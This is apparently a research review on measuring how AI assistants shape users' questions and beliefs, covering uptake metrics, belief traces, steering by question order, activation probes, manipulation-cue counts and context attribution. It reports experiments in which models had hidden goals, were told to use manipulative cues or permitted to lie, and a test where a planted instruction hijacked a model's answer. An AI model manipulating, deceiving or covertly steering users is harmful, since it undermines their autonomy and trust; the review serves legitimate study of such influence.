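U3 reads, "My hands are often cold. Which thyroid test should I ask for?" If U2 was just "Yes, please", U3 contains three new concepts: cold hands, the thyroid and testing. The assistant had raised the thyroid in A1 and cold hands in A2 but hadn't mentioned tests, so concept uptake is 2/3.

The score depends on how the researcher divides the sentence into concepts. If "thyroid test" counts as a single concept, the score falls to 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the user had written "Yes, tell me about the thyroid" in U2, because the thyroid would no longer be new in U3. Researchers would need to settle such rules before looking at the results.

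Measuring uptake also requires comparing each user turn with the user's own earlier words. *CIG* (2026), a paper on deliberative discussions, instead measures the share of words in each contribution that no one has used so far. This helps show who moves a discussion forward, but it wouldn't count the thyroid as new in U3, because the assistant had already mentioned it.

A user's earlier messages may be too short to show what they already had in mind. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, a study of 78 people learning German. Learners first described a picture alone, then talked to a partner to find differences between their pictures. Each did this once with a classmate and once with a voice AI. The solo description showed which words a learner already used, and the researchers scored each word only when it first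 appeared in the learner's speech. A chat study could similarly ask people to describe their problem before the assistant replies. If the user had listed cold hands then, the phrase in U3 would no longer count as uptake.

Learners took up more language from the AI, but the AI also talked more, which gave them more to copy. After controlling for the amount of input, Scheinberg and colleagues still found that learners echoed the AI's grammatical patterns more strongly. The imbalance is even greater in written chat. In the *ThoughtTrace* conversations (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the median user message had 13 tokens (words or parts of words) and the median assistant message had 561. A reply that long will mention many things the user was about to bring up anyway. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher could compare the user's next message with replies the assistant gave to other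 people who asked the same opening question.

### What users were thinking

Jin and colleagues also asked people to note privately, as they chatted, why they sent messages and how they reacted to replies. Each of the 1,058 participants used one of 20 models for two everyday tasks of their own choosing, with up to ten minutes per task. The dataset contains 10,174 of these notes and 17,058 messages.

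GPT-5.4 labelled how each user message related to the one before. It classed 57.0% as extending or building on the previous task, 12.5% as completely new requests and about 5% as retries or variations. The rest were opening messages. Excluding those, about three-quarters of messages were extensions.

This could mean that each answer leads to the next question, or that users were working through lists they had made beforehand. The labeller couldn't distinguish between the two because it was given only the user's current and previous messages, not the assistant's reply between them.

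In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined whether later prompts in real chat logs needed the earlier conversation. A model could answer 36.4% of them from the prompt alone. The assistant could still have influenced those prompts. U3, for example, is self-contained, but two of its concepts may have come from the assistant. Conversely, one user in the logs wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a method for visualizing data. The request makes no sense without the earlier messages, but switching methods may have been entirely the user's idea.

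The notes collected by Jin and colleagues show how far the results of these measures can differ. One user asked for a three-day workout plan. The assistant provided one, added nutrition advice with a target of 2,200 to 2,500 kcal a day, and offered to adjust the workouts. The user ignored that offer and asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 kcal. An entailment label would probably be "not followed", while concept uptake would count the calorie target. The user's private reaction was "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition", but they seem to have based their next question on the nutrition advice.

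Another user wanted help with anxiety, and the assistant ended every reply with a question. The user answered the first three, which would probably count as three successful cases of steering. After two more questions, they wrote, "Why do you always ask me questions instead of giving me solutions?"

Users mostly extended the task whether their last reaction was positive or negative, so continuing a conversation is poor evidence that someone liked its direction. Language models can't reliably infer what the log leaves out. Three leading models of the time tried to infer users' notes on their reasons and reactions from the conversations, and another model scored the guesses from 1 to 5 for similarity to the actual notes. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

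In one case, GPT-5.4 misjudged why a learner motorcyclist asked, "Is it a must for a riders licence" after reading an explanation of a bike's switches. It guessed that the user wanted to know whether the test covered the switches, but the user's stated reason was avoiding arrest and accidents. A model that labels influence could similarly attribute a question to the assistant's last answer when it came from a worry the user already had.

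Writing notes may change how users chat, and users can report only the thoughts they are aware of. The categories used to sort their reasons include starting a task (36.9%), continuing one (21.4%) and giving context or constraints (13.1%), but no category covers "the assistant gave me the idea". Researchers could look for this in the original notes. For example, one person learning the piano wrote that they had answered the AI's question and added some context.

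### Narrower exploration

Measures based on single messages don't show which questions a person never asks. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, studied this by randomly assigning people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google with AI summaries turned off. For eight days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day on a set subtopic and described their search in a diary. The researchers coded the entries from days two to eight, 98 from ChatGPT users and 140 from Google users.

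| Behaviour described in the entry | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow question | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Browsed without a specific need | 9.2% | 44.3% |
| Followed up on their own initiative | 36.7% | 27.9% |
| Followed up on a suggestion from the tool | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Came away with something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 46.9% | 6.4% |

Based on the fourth row, accepted suggestions appear to account for little of the difference. But diaries probably undercount them, because people may not bother to record accepting an offer. One ChatGPT user asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain. ChatGPT gave them a meal plan, offered a grocery list and then supplied it. Another user, who was asking about science, complained that ChatGPT's follow-up prompts "steered the conversation towards diet-related topics".

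Much of the narrowing happened before ChatGPT had replied. Users included their height, weight and activity level in their first question of the day, which Mittal and colleagues attribute partly to the feeling of talking to someone. Others reopened an earlier chat. One user asked a broad question and got a personalized answer because ChatGPT had kept their details from the day before. A method that compares each assistant message with the user's next reply would miss this, so the inquiry trajectory has to include earlier conversations and the design of the tool.

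The differences in the table are large, but only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished, compared with 21 of 40 for Google. If people who disliked chatting were more likely to quit, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Each person also contributed up to seven entries, so a few people with strong habits could account for much of any difference. Mittal and colleagues advise against treating the counts as quantitative measurements.

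The evidence that narrower exploration harmed learning is weaker still. The ChatGPT group scored 11.62 on the final test and the Google group 12.86. The reported p-value of 0.069 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. Google users did significantly better on two of the nine multiple-choice questions, including one on reading a nutrition label, but the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

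### Steering by choosing the questions

An assistant can also narrow someone's options by asking questions. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, analyse this with a mathematical model. A platform has a list of options, and each is worth one amount to the user and another to the platform. The platform knows its own payoffs, but neither side knows the user's values at the start. The conversation goes like this:

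1. The platform divides the options into groups and asks the user to choose one.
2. The user learns the average value of each group, but not the value of each option, and picks the group with the highest average.
3. The platform divides that group again, and so on until one option is left.

The order of the questions can change the outcome even though the user makes every choice. Suppose there are four restaurants, with these values to the user:

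| | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 2 |
| Meat | 6 | 8 |

If the assistant first asks "Fish or meat?", fish averages 6 and meat averages 7, so the user picks meat, then formal, and gets a restaurant worth 8. If it first asks "Casual or formal?", casual averages 8 and formal averages 5, so the user picks casual, then fish, and gets the restaurant worth 10.

This power is limited because the average value of the user's chosen group never falls from one step to the next. Whenever a group is split, at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's. The final choice must therefore be worth at least the average of the full list, which is 6.5 here. That rules out two of the restaurants. If the platform knew the user's values, it could get the user to choose either of the other two with a single question. For example, it could ask "The formal meat restaurant, or something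 else?", which gives the user a choice between a value of 8 and an average of 6.

The user also has no reason to feel misled. Someone who ends up with the restaurant worth 8 first turned down the fish restaurants, which averaged 6, and then the casual meat restaurant, also worth 6. They never find out that one fish restaurant was worth 10, so asking users whether they were happy with their choices wouldn't reveal this kind of steering.

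The platform doesn't know the user's values, so Banchio and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case, comparing the platform's payoff with what it could have earned if it had known them. The best policy always starts by recommending a single option against "something else", but any fixed order can do very badly. Suppose the platform earns 10 from each of restaurants 1, 2 and 3, and 1 from restaurant 4, and always recommends restaurant 1 first. A user values restaurant 4 at 1, restaurant 2 at 1/3 and the others at 0. The user rejects restaurant 1, which raises the average value of the remaining options to 4/9. Restaurant 2 is now below average, so the user will end up at restaurant 4 whatever the platform asks next, and the platform earns 1. If it had recommended restaurant 2 first, the user would have been indifferent between that and "something else". The model settles ties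 in the platform's favour, so the platform would have earned 10.

If the platform instead chooses its first recommendation at random from the three profitable restaurants, it earns an average of 4 from this user, or 40% of the maximum. In general, the best random policy guarantees more than 1/(n − 1) of the maximum, where n is the number of options, and no policy can guarantee a higher fraction for every set of payoffs. These fractions measure the platform's earnings, not whether the user gets a good restaurant.

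Users are better protected when they can go elsewhere. If they don't know about the hidden options and won't leave, the platform does best by showing only its most profitable option. If they may leave for an alternative whose value the platform doesn't know, its best policy is to give every option some chance of appearing.

The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that users know nothing about the options in advance and never think ahead. A real user who had heard about the casual fish restaurant could ask for it. The model fits best when people are exploring an unfamiliar subject, which is also when they are likely to want an assistant's help. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio extends the argument to current events, where an assistant's choice and ordering of sources affect how people form opinions. A1's offer in the tiredness conversation has a similar structure, with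 a choice between the thyroid and something else.

A chat log contains the question the assistant asked but not the others it could have asked, and in the restaurant example the outcome depends on which one it asks. Randomization makes a single log even less informative, because two identical users could get different first questions. But researchers with many logs and a record of the random choices could compare users who got different questions, as randomized tests of suggested questions do.

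## Finding the message at which a belief moved

A chat log can show that someone accepted an offer or repeated an idea, but people also change their minds without typing anything that reveals it. Researchers therefore have to ask them what they believe. Most studies ask once before the conversation and once after it. In the tiredness conversation, those two ratings would show the user's belief in a thyroid problem rising from 10 to 40, but not the peak of 55 after A2. If A3 had brought the belief back down to 10, the ratings would show no change.

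### Rating the belief after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected belief traces with a platform called PersuasionTrace. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then discuss it with a language model that argues for one side. They rate their agreement again after each of the model's messages and once more at the end.

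The overall score is:

change = (belief after − belief before) × direction

The direction is +1 if the model argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against it. The platform makes the model argue for the statement when the first rating is 50 or below, and against it otherwise. Someone who starts at 80 and ends at 60 has moved 20 points in the direction the model argued, so they score +20.

Applying the same formula to each pair of neighbouring ratings shows where the change happened:

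| Rated after | Belief | Change since the last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | |
| A1 (lists causes, offers thyroid signs) | 20 | +10 |
| A2 (lists thyroid signs) | 55 | +35 |
| A3 (adds that low iron causes cold hands) | 40 | −15 |

The three changes add up to 30, the before-and-after figure. The direction is +1 for every message because the user started below 50, but nobody had told this assistant to argue for anything. A3 gives a reason to doubt the thyroid explanation. If the researcher set the direction separately for each message, A3 would score +15, because the belief moved in the direction the message supported.

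Each change also includes the effect of anything the user thought or wrote since the last rating, such as the remark about cold hands just before A3. An extra rating right before each assistant message would separate that effect from the effect of the message, but would double the number of questions.

A trace also covers only the statement the researcher chose. A3 probably raised the user's belief in low iron, but the researcher did not ask about that belief. Moore and colleagues had some participants rate several related beliefs, but only before and after the conversation.

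### People who moved and people who didn't

The human data consist of 255 completed rounds, each with a different participant, collected between January and May 2026. The persuader was GPT-5.

| Condition | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Set statement, by text | 32 |
| Set statement, by text, with ratings of related beliefs | 84 |
| The participant's own decision, such as whether to leave a job | 106 |
| Set statement, by voice | 24 |
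| Control: rated one statement but discussed something unrelated | 9 |

Most conversations had four "turns", which in this paper seem to be pairs of messages, one from each side. The model was much pushier than an ordinary assistant. Its instructions allowed it to lie and told it to persuade "as if your life depends on it", in messages of no more than 300 characters.

To look for typical patterns, Moore and colleagues took the 84 traces with related beliefs, all about the statement "Social media are making people stupid." They sorted these with k-means, a method that divides data into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to its group's average. They chose two groups:

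- 44 people barely moved. Their average change was 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4 points out of 100.
- 40 people moved a lot. Their average change was 0.437, or about 44 points. Most of it came early, and they then drifted part of the way back and levelled off.

These participants' beliefs drifted back even though the persuader was still arguing for the same side, whereas the belief in the tiredness conversation fell after A3 brought in new information. The participants may have thought of objections, or overreacted in their first ratings. The average curve could also look the same whether everyone moved back a little or a few people moved back completely.

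It is less clear that there are two kinds of people. K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for. If 84 people's changes were spread evenly between 0 and 48 points, it would split them near the middle into groups averaging about 12 and 36 points. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that total movement largely determines their groups. To support the claim of two types, they would need to show that two groups describe the data better than a continuous spread, and to find the same groups with other statements.

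Part of the split may come from people's starting beliefs. At least 54 of the 84 began at 65 or above, so the model tried to lower their belief. Someone who starts at 95 can fall much further than someone who starts at 65. The odds of being in the group that moved were about 2.8 times as high for people whose starting belief was one standard deviation higher.

The early movement fits with evidence from a much larger study. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. In their second experiment, 336 people had a dialogue with the AI and 364 received a single message tailored to their belief. Replacing the dialogue with one message did not substantially weaken the effect. This doesn't prove that the first message of a dialogue produces most of the effect, because a message meant to stand alone may contain more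 arguments than an opening one.

### Appeals to authority

Moore and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of argument worked better. GPT-5.1 scored each persuader message from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant) for logic, emotion and authority, the three means of persuasion in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Authority here mainly means speakers building up their own credibility, for example by mentioning their profession.

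In the 32 rounds with a set statement and no extra ratings, an increase of one standard deviation in appeals to authority was associated with about 10 points less persuasion (p = 0.048). The estimate for logic was almost as negative, at about 9 points (p = 0.112), so these results don't show that authority backfires while logic doesn't. The result for authority has some outside support, since Moore and colleagues found a negative association in 750 conversations from an earlier dataset, DebateGPT.

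Emotion had no clear association with persuasion in either of these datasets. Among the 84 people in the cluster analysis, however, those who received more emotional appeals were more likely to be in the group whose beliefs moved. With samples this small, such differences could easily be due to chance.

It also matters whether participants thought they were talking to a person or an AI. "As a doctor, I see this every day" might impress someone who thinks a person wrote it and put off someone who knows an AI did. Moore and colleagues say in one place that they told participants about the AI system beforehand, and in another that they did so afterwards.

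These analyses average each score over all the persuader's messages, then compare the average with the overall change in belief or, in the cluster analysis, with the group the person fell into, so none of them links a particular message to the change that followed it. Comparing each message's scores with the change immediately after it would make better use of the traces.

### Changes that persuasion didn't cause

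A person's ratings can vary even when their belief stays the same. Suppose someone's settled view is 50, but they are equally likely to answer 40 or 60 each time they are asked. If they first answer 40, the model argues for the statement. Their later ratings average 50, which gives a score of +10. If they first answer 60, the model argues against the statement, and the fall to an average of 50 also gives +10. In both cases, the model seems to have moved them by 10 points, although their view hasn't changed.

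This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. In a trace, the whole artificial change appears at the first message, because later ratings all average 50, so the opening message will look persuasive whatever it contains. The problem mainly affects people near the middle of the scale, since someone whose view is around 90 gets the same opposing argument whether they answer 80 or 100. The effect is much too small to explain shifts of 44 points, but it could account for a good part of a 10-point shift.

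To address this problem, researchers can run control conversations, in which people rate the statement at the same points but talk about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The control group's average change estimates how much ratings change without persuasion, and researchers can subtract it. Moore and colleagues compared three persuasion conditions with a control group, and all three produced significantly more change. However, the control group had only nine people, so its baseline is a rough estimate. They also collected data from some groups at different times, so the groups may differ in other ways.

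Costello and colleagues had to deal with regression to the mean for a different reason. They kept only people who rated their conspiracy belief at 50 or above, and some of those people would have scored that high by chance. In the second experiment, they randomly assigned participants to conditions, and 203 of the participants they analysed had control conversations about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

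Another solution is to ask for two ratings before the conversation starts. Researchers could use the first to choose which side the model argues and the second as the starting point. This removes the bias if the random errors in the two ratings are unrelated.

Repeated questions can also change the belief they measure. People may stick close to their last answer to seem consistent, as Moore and colleagues warn, or think harder about the statement because someone keeps asking about it. *Just the Facts* checks for a related problem. Participants normally wrote down their evidence for the conspiracy theory before giving their first rating, which might itself have changed the belief. The AI's effect persisted when 137 people gave the rating first, but this doesn't test the effect of questions between messages. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some people to rate the statement only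 before and after the conversation, and compare their final ratings with those of people who rated it throughout.

Simulations avoid the problem. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), the simulated people kept no memory of having answered the survey, so answering it couldn't influence what they did next.

The problem is worse in exploratory conversations. To get the starting rating of 10 in the tiredness example, someone must ask the user about the thyroid before A1 mentions it. That question would introduce the idea, so the word "thyroid" in U3 would no longer be good evidence of uptake from A1. Asking the user to list possible causes and rate each one would avoid this, although the trace for the thyroid would then begin only when the user first named it.

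### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

Most conversations come with no ratings at all. A linear probe offers a cheap way to estimate persuasion from the transcript alone. It is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads text. The steps are:

1. Give a language model the transcript up to a certain message.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the model, a long list of numbers called h.
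3. Multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability.
4. Repeat after the next message to get a curve over the conversation.

For a yes-or-no question, the third step computes the probability p = σ(w·h + b), where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples.

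Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to detect whether the persuader succeeded, which strategy they used (logic, emotion or credibility), and the listener's personality. GPT-4o generated the training conversations, about 100 for each label. The probes were trained on the activations of a different and much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3b, as it processed those conversations.

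On DailyPersuasion, a set of conversations also written by GPT models, the persuasion probe was right about 91% of individual messages from the listener and 95% of whole conversations. The second figure is less impressive because most of the conversations ended in persuasion, so another probe that leaned heavily towards answering "persuaded" scored 97%.

The researchers then tried to find where in a conversation persuasion happened. After each message, they measured how well the probe could distinguish successful conversations from unsuccessful ones. In DailyPersuasion, the probe did poorly until the last one or two messages, when its performance rose sharply. In PersuasionforGood, one person tries to get another to donate to Save the Children. These conversations average 20 messages, and the probe did best at messages 8, 10 and 12.

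The difference probably reflects how the conversations are structured. In the ones GPT wrote, listeners tend to raise doubts until the end and then give in. The human conversations begin with small talk, reach the request around the middle and end with practical details and goodbyes. To check the timing, Jaipersaud and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to identify the message where each listener was persuaded, and its answers showed a similar pattern. They checked some of these answers by hand and disagreed with 4 of 26 for PersuasionforGood and none for DailyPersuasion.

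But both methods locate the message where persuasion becomes visible, which may come well after the belief changed. In one of the human conversations, the listener said "sure" at message 4, before hearing which charity it was, and named an amount at message 16. This person may have been willing to give from the start. A rating before the first message would have shown whether that was true, but the probe used only the text.

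PersuasionforGood contained too few examples of failed persuasion, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more. The probe could therefore have separated some conversations by detecting differences between human and GPT writing.

Individual curves show other errors. In one failed conversation, the estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the listener refused to donate, then rose again during the polite goodbyes. Elsewhere, the estimate of a listener's agreeableness dropped after they asked for more information. The strategy labels are also uncertain. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on them only moderately, with a kappa of 0.33, so it is hard to say which labels are correct.

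Even a probe without these errors couldn't measure the user's belief directly. Its only input is the model's activations, which the model computes from the transcript alone. Suppose two people send the same messages in the tiredness conversation. One is now fairly sure they have a thyroid problem, and the other thinks it's unlikely but wants to rule it out. The activations would be the same for both, so the probe would give the same output.

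Activations also contain information about the model's own position. Pradhan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user's stated opinion matched the side the model took when forced to choose. In its replies, one model, Ministral, followed the user's opinion on policy questions almost perfectly. A probe could still identify Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. Someone who trains a probe to detect a user's agreement should therefore check that it isn't detecting the model's agreement instead.

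The best check would be to train or test probes on conversations with belief traces, using people's ratings as the labels. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs before and after 1,035 conversations about everyday problems, such as loneliness or whether to start investing, and tested how well leading models could predict the changes from the text. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Predicting the change at each message would probably be harder.

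### Counting manipulative cues

Researchers can look for signs of manipulation in the assistant's messages instead of estimating what the user believes. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signs accompany real changes in belief. It included nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

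Each participant rated their view from 0 to 100 and was then randomly assigned to one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: they talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its prompt told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
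- Control: they read cards that favoured one side.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated their view again and decided whether to take real-looking actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

In the policy conversations only, a language model judged whether each response contained any of eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning another group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception.

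| Public policy | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | |
| Switched sides, if they began on the opposite side | About 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, if they began neutral or on the same side | 56% | 55% | 47% |

Explicit steering made cues more than three times as common, but neither measure of belief differed significantly between the two AI conditions. A modest effect is still possible, because the counts are compatible with explicit steering raising the rate of switching sides by nearly ten percentage points.

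The results differed for health, where 55% of people switched sides with explicit steering, compared with 41% with non-explicit steering and 46% with cards. The cues may have worked better in health, but nobody counted them in those conversations. The two prompts could also have changed the model's replies in other ways. Participants found the explicitly steered health assistant more knowledgeable and less repetitive than the non-explicitly steered one.

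Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations that contained a given cue with those that didn't. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning a group and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory. The researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons, and they revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering.

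Shen and colleagues found a similar result in conversations with GPT-4o. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, including the prompts used by Jaipersaud and colleagues, and none of the results correlated with the size of the belief change. The researchers measured size without direction, so someone who moved 20 points away from the model's goal counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. This could hide a real relationship.

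More cues might not mean more influence, because people may notice an appeal to guilt and resent it, or because cues may take up space that the model could have used for evidence. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments was the only change that substantially weakened its effect. Larger falls in conspiracy belief were also associated with factual argument, but not with storytelling or rapport. In the DeepMind study, both versions of the assistant could present one-sided arguments, which may account for most of their persuasive effect.

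The count is also unreliable. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones, which the researchers drew from responses that an earlier version had flagged. Experts agreed with its labels only slightly more than chance would predict. Random mistakes like these tend to make real correlations look weaker.

The correlations can even have the wrong sign if the model adapts to the user. Suppose that an appeal to fear raises anyone's chance of changing their mind by 10 percentage points, but the model mostly uses it on people who are resisting:

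| Changed their mind | No appeal to fear | Appeal to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Easily persuaded people | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Resistant people | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Everyone | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

The appeal helps with both groups, but it seems to backfire when the groups are combined. Combining groups in this way could also explain the negative result for appeals to authority in PersuasionTrace.

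Belief traces could partly correct for this, because they record how far someone had moved before a cue appeared. Among people with similar ratings at that point, researchers could compare those who received an appeal to fear next with those who didn't. Akbulut and colleagues' data can't support this comparison because they collected no ratings during their conversations. PersuasionTrace has the ratings, but probably too few rounds for a reliable answer.

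## Computing which earlier messages a text depends on

Without belief ratings, researchers have only the text of a conversation. Context attribution uses a language model to estimate which earlier passages a later passage depends on. Researchers developed it for text written by models, so applying it to a user's messages takes an extra step and supports a weaker conclusion.

### Removing passages from the context

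A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. This number is usually tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into addition. To test whether a target text depends on an earlier passage, they remove that passage and calculate the fall in the target's log-probability:

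drop = log p(target | full context) − log p(target | context without the passage)

The target text stays fixed, so the model doesn't generate anything new. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and a drop of one nat means the target is about 2.7 times less likely.

Testing every sentence of a long context separately is slow. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed removing many at once:

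1. Split the context into passages, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, keeping each passage with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability of the target text given what is left.
3. Repeat with new random selections, at least 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which passages were present. The weight of each passage is its attribution score.

The linear model predicts log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1 and log odds have no such limits. Suppose a researcher wants to know where the words "low iron" in A3 came from in the tiredness conversation. They remove A1, which listed low iron as a possible cause, and U3, the question that A3 answers, in every combination. The probabilities here are invented:

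| Messages present | Probability of "low iron" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and U3 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| U3 only | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| A1 only | 0.27 | −1.0 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.9 |

Removing A1 lowers the log odds by about 2, removing U3 lowers them by about 1, and removing both lowers them by about 3. A linear model with weights of about 2 for A1 and 1 for U3 therefore fits well. Linear models fit badly when two messages contain the same information, because removing either one changes little while the other remains. Shapley values are one way to divide credit in such cases. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates them for individual words.

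Real contexts can have more passages than the number of removals a researcher can run. To need fewer removals, ContextCite assumes that only a few sentences matter for any given statement and uses a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. In one example, it needed only 32 removals for a context of 98 sentences. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 removals did at least as well as the simpler methods that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried, including ranking sentences by how similar their meaning was to the statement.

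The scores measure what contributed to a text, which may differ from what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, nothing in the context supports the false statement, but removing the misread sentence will make that statement less likely. A test of whether one passage follows from another would miss this influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in the context that hijacked the model's answer. ContextCite gave the planted instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that it can find strong influences.

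### Cheaper scores from attention

Each removal requires another pass through the model. Using attention weights instead takes less computation because the model calculates them anyway. Language models contain hundreds of components called attention heads, and each head assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the next step of the calculation.

The obvious way to turn attention weights into scores, averaging them over all heads, is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, it performed nearly as well as the removal method for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. An example in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) helps explain why. When a model was answering a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head gave high weights to the three distances in the article, while two others gave high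 weights to words with no apparent connection to the question.

Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score of a passage = sum over all heads of (the head's coefficient × the attention it gives the passage)

Fitting the coefficients for a model involved running 32 removals on each of 2,000 examples and choosing the values that best predicted the effects. This requires about 64,000 passes, but only once. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single pass, and the scores are about as good as those from many removals. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as ones learned for a specific task.

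### Following the chain back through a conversation

Both methods give each earlier passage a single score for its effect on the target. This works for a question about a document, but less well for a conversation, where earlier messages depend on each other. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, show the problem with an airline's AI agent, which told a customer in message 28 that their travel insurance would provide a full refund. (They call every message a "turn", including the results that software tools return to the agent.)

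The claim came from message 24, where the agent decided the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's health reason in message 23 and an insurance entry in a booking record in message 9. It had found the record through a series of searches that started from the user ID in message 3. A single pass of attribution scored message 27 highest, but that message confirmed the booking's cancellation and contained nothing about insurance. The pass missed messages 3 and 23.

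One-pass scoring misses such sources because a later message already contains what the model needs from them. Once message 24 states that the customer is eligible, the model can write message 28 without using the health reason or the booking record again. Removing either would barely change the probability of message 28 if message 24 stayed. Tang and colleagues call this "provenance collapse". Any summary can cause it, since the model can use a good summary in place of the original text.

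Tokengeist gets around this by repeating the attribution at each step:

1. Score every sentence before the target passage, using AT2, averaged attention or any other method. Each message gets the score of its strongest sentence.
2. Keep the three messages with the highest scores.
3. If a message came from the user or is a system message (the developer's instructions to the model), stop there.
4. If it came from the assistant, make the whole message the new target and return to step 1.
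5. If it is a tool result, go to the assistant message that called the tool and continue from there.
6. Stop after eight links. Then, for each message, discard any link that scores less than 85% of that message's strongest link.

The resulting graph shows which messages the target drew on, which messages those drew on, and so on. With attention scores, a trace took about 0.6 seconds on the shorter conversations, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass.

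### How well the traces match the reference graphs

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 target passages from 685 conversations in two existing datasets, ConFETTI and TauBench. In these conversations, AI agents used tools for tasks such as booking travel and handling returns. Each passage has a reference graph of the messages it depends on, with chains of up to 17 links.

The main result is a rise in source recall from 11–38% with one pass to 82–94% with Tokengeist. Source recall is the share of original sources in the reference graph that the method finds. These ranges match the results for averaged attention with four models:

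| Measure | Dataset | One pass | Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall | ConFETTI | 28.0–37.5% | 89.5–94.1% |
| Source recall | TauBench | 11.4–18.6% | 82.5–89.1% |
| Link score (F1) | ConFETTI | 35.6–39.5% | 65.7–73.0% |
| Link score (F1) | TauBench | 15.6–20.6% | 50.0–55.0% |

The link score is stricter because it also penalizes false links. It combines the share of predicted links that are in the reference graph with the share of reference links that the method found. Even with Tokengeist, the link score is only a little over 50% on TauBench, where the chains are longer. The gains also depend on the scoring method. With AttnTrace, repetition improved source recall in every direct comparison, but recall varied by model and dataset, from as high as 55% in a single pass to as low as 38% with Tokengeist.

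High source recall is weak evidence that a trace followed the right path, because a method that keeps working backwards until it reaches user messages will find many of the original sources even if it gets most of the links wrong. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a simple measure of text similarity, applying it repeatedly raised source recall on TauBench from 39.8% to 76.5%, but the link score reached only 14.7%.

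Sources were harder to find in one pass when they were further back in the conversation, and also when more links separated them from the target. Among ConFETTI sources five to nine messages before the target, one pass with averaged attention found 39.7% of those one link away and 7.7% of those at least four links away. Tokengeist found 86.8% of those at least four links away.

The reference graphs are mostly the work of models, and no person drew one from scratch. GPT-5.4 chose the target passages, four GPT models independently drew a graph for each, and a majority vote usually decided which graph to keep. One researcher chose the graphs for about 50 disputed cases without knowing which model had drawn each one. Three researchers also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's original graphs and accepted 95 as correct or nearly correct. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a careful annotation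 scheme, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and can't show what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

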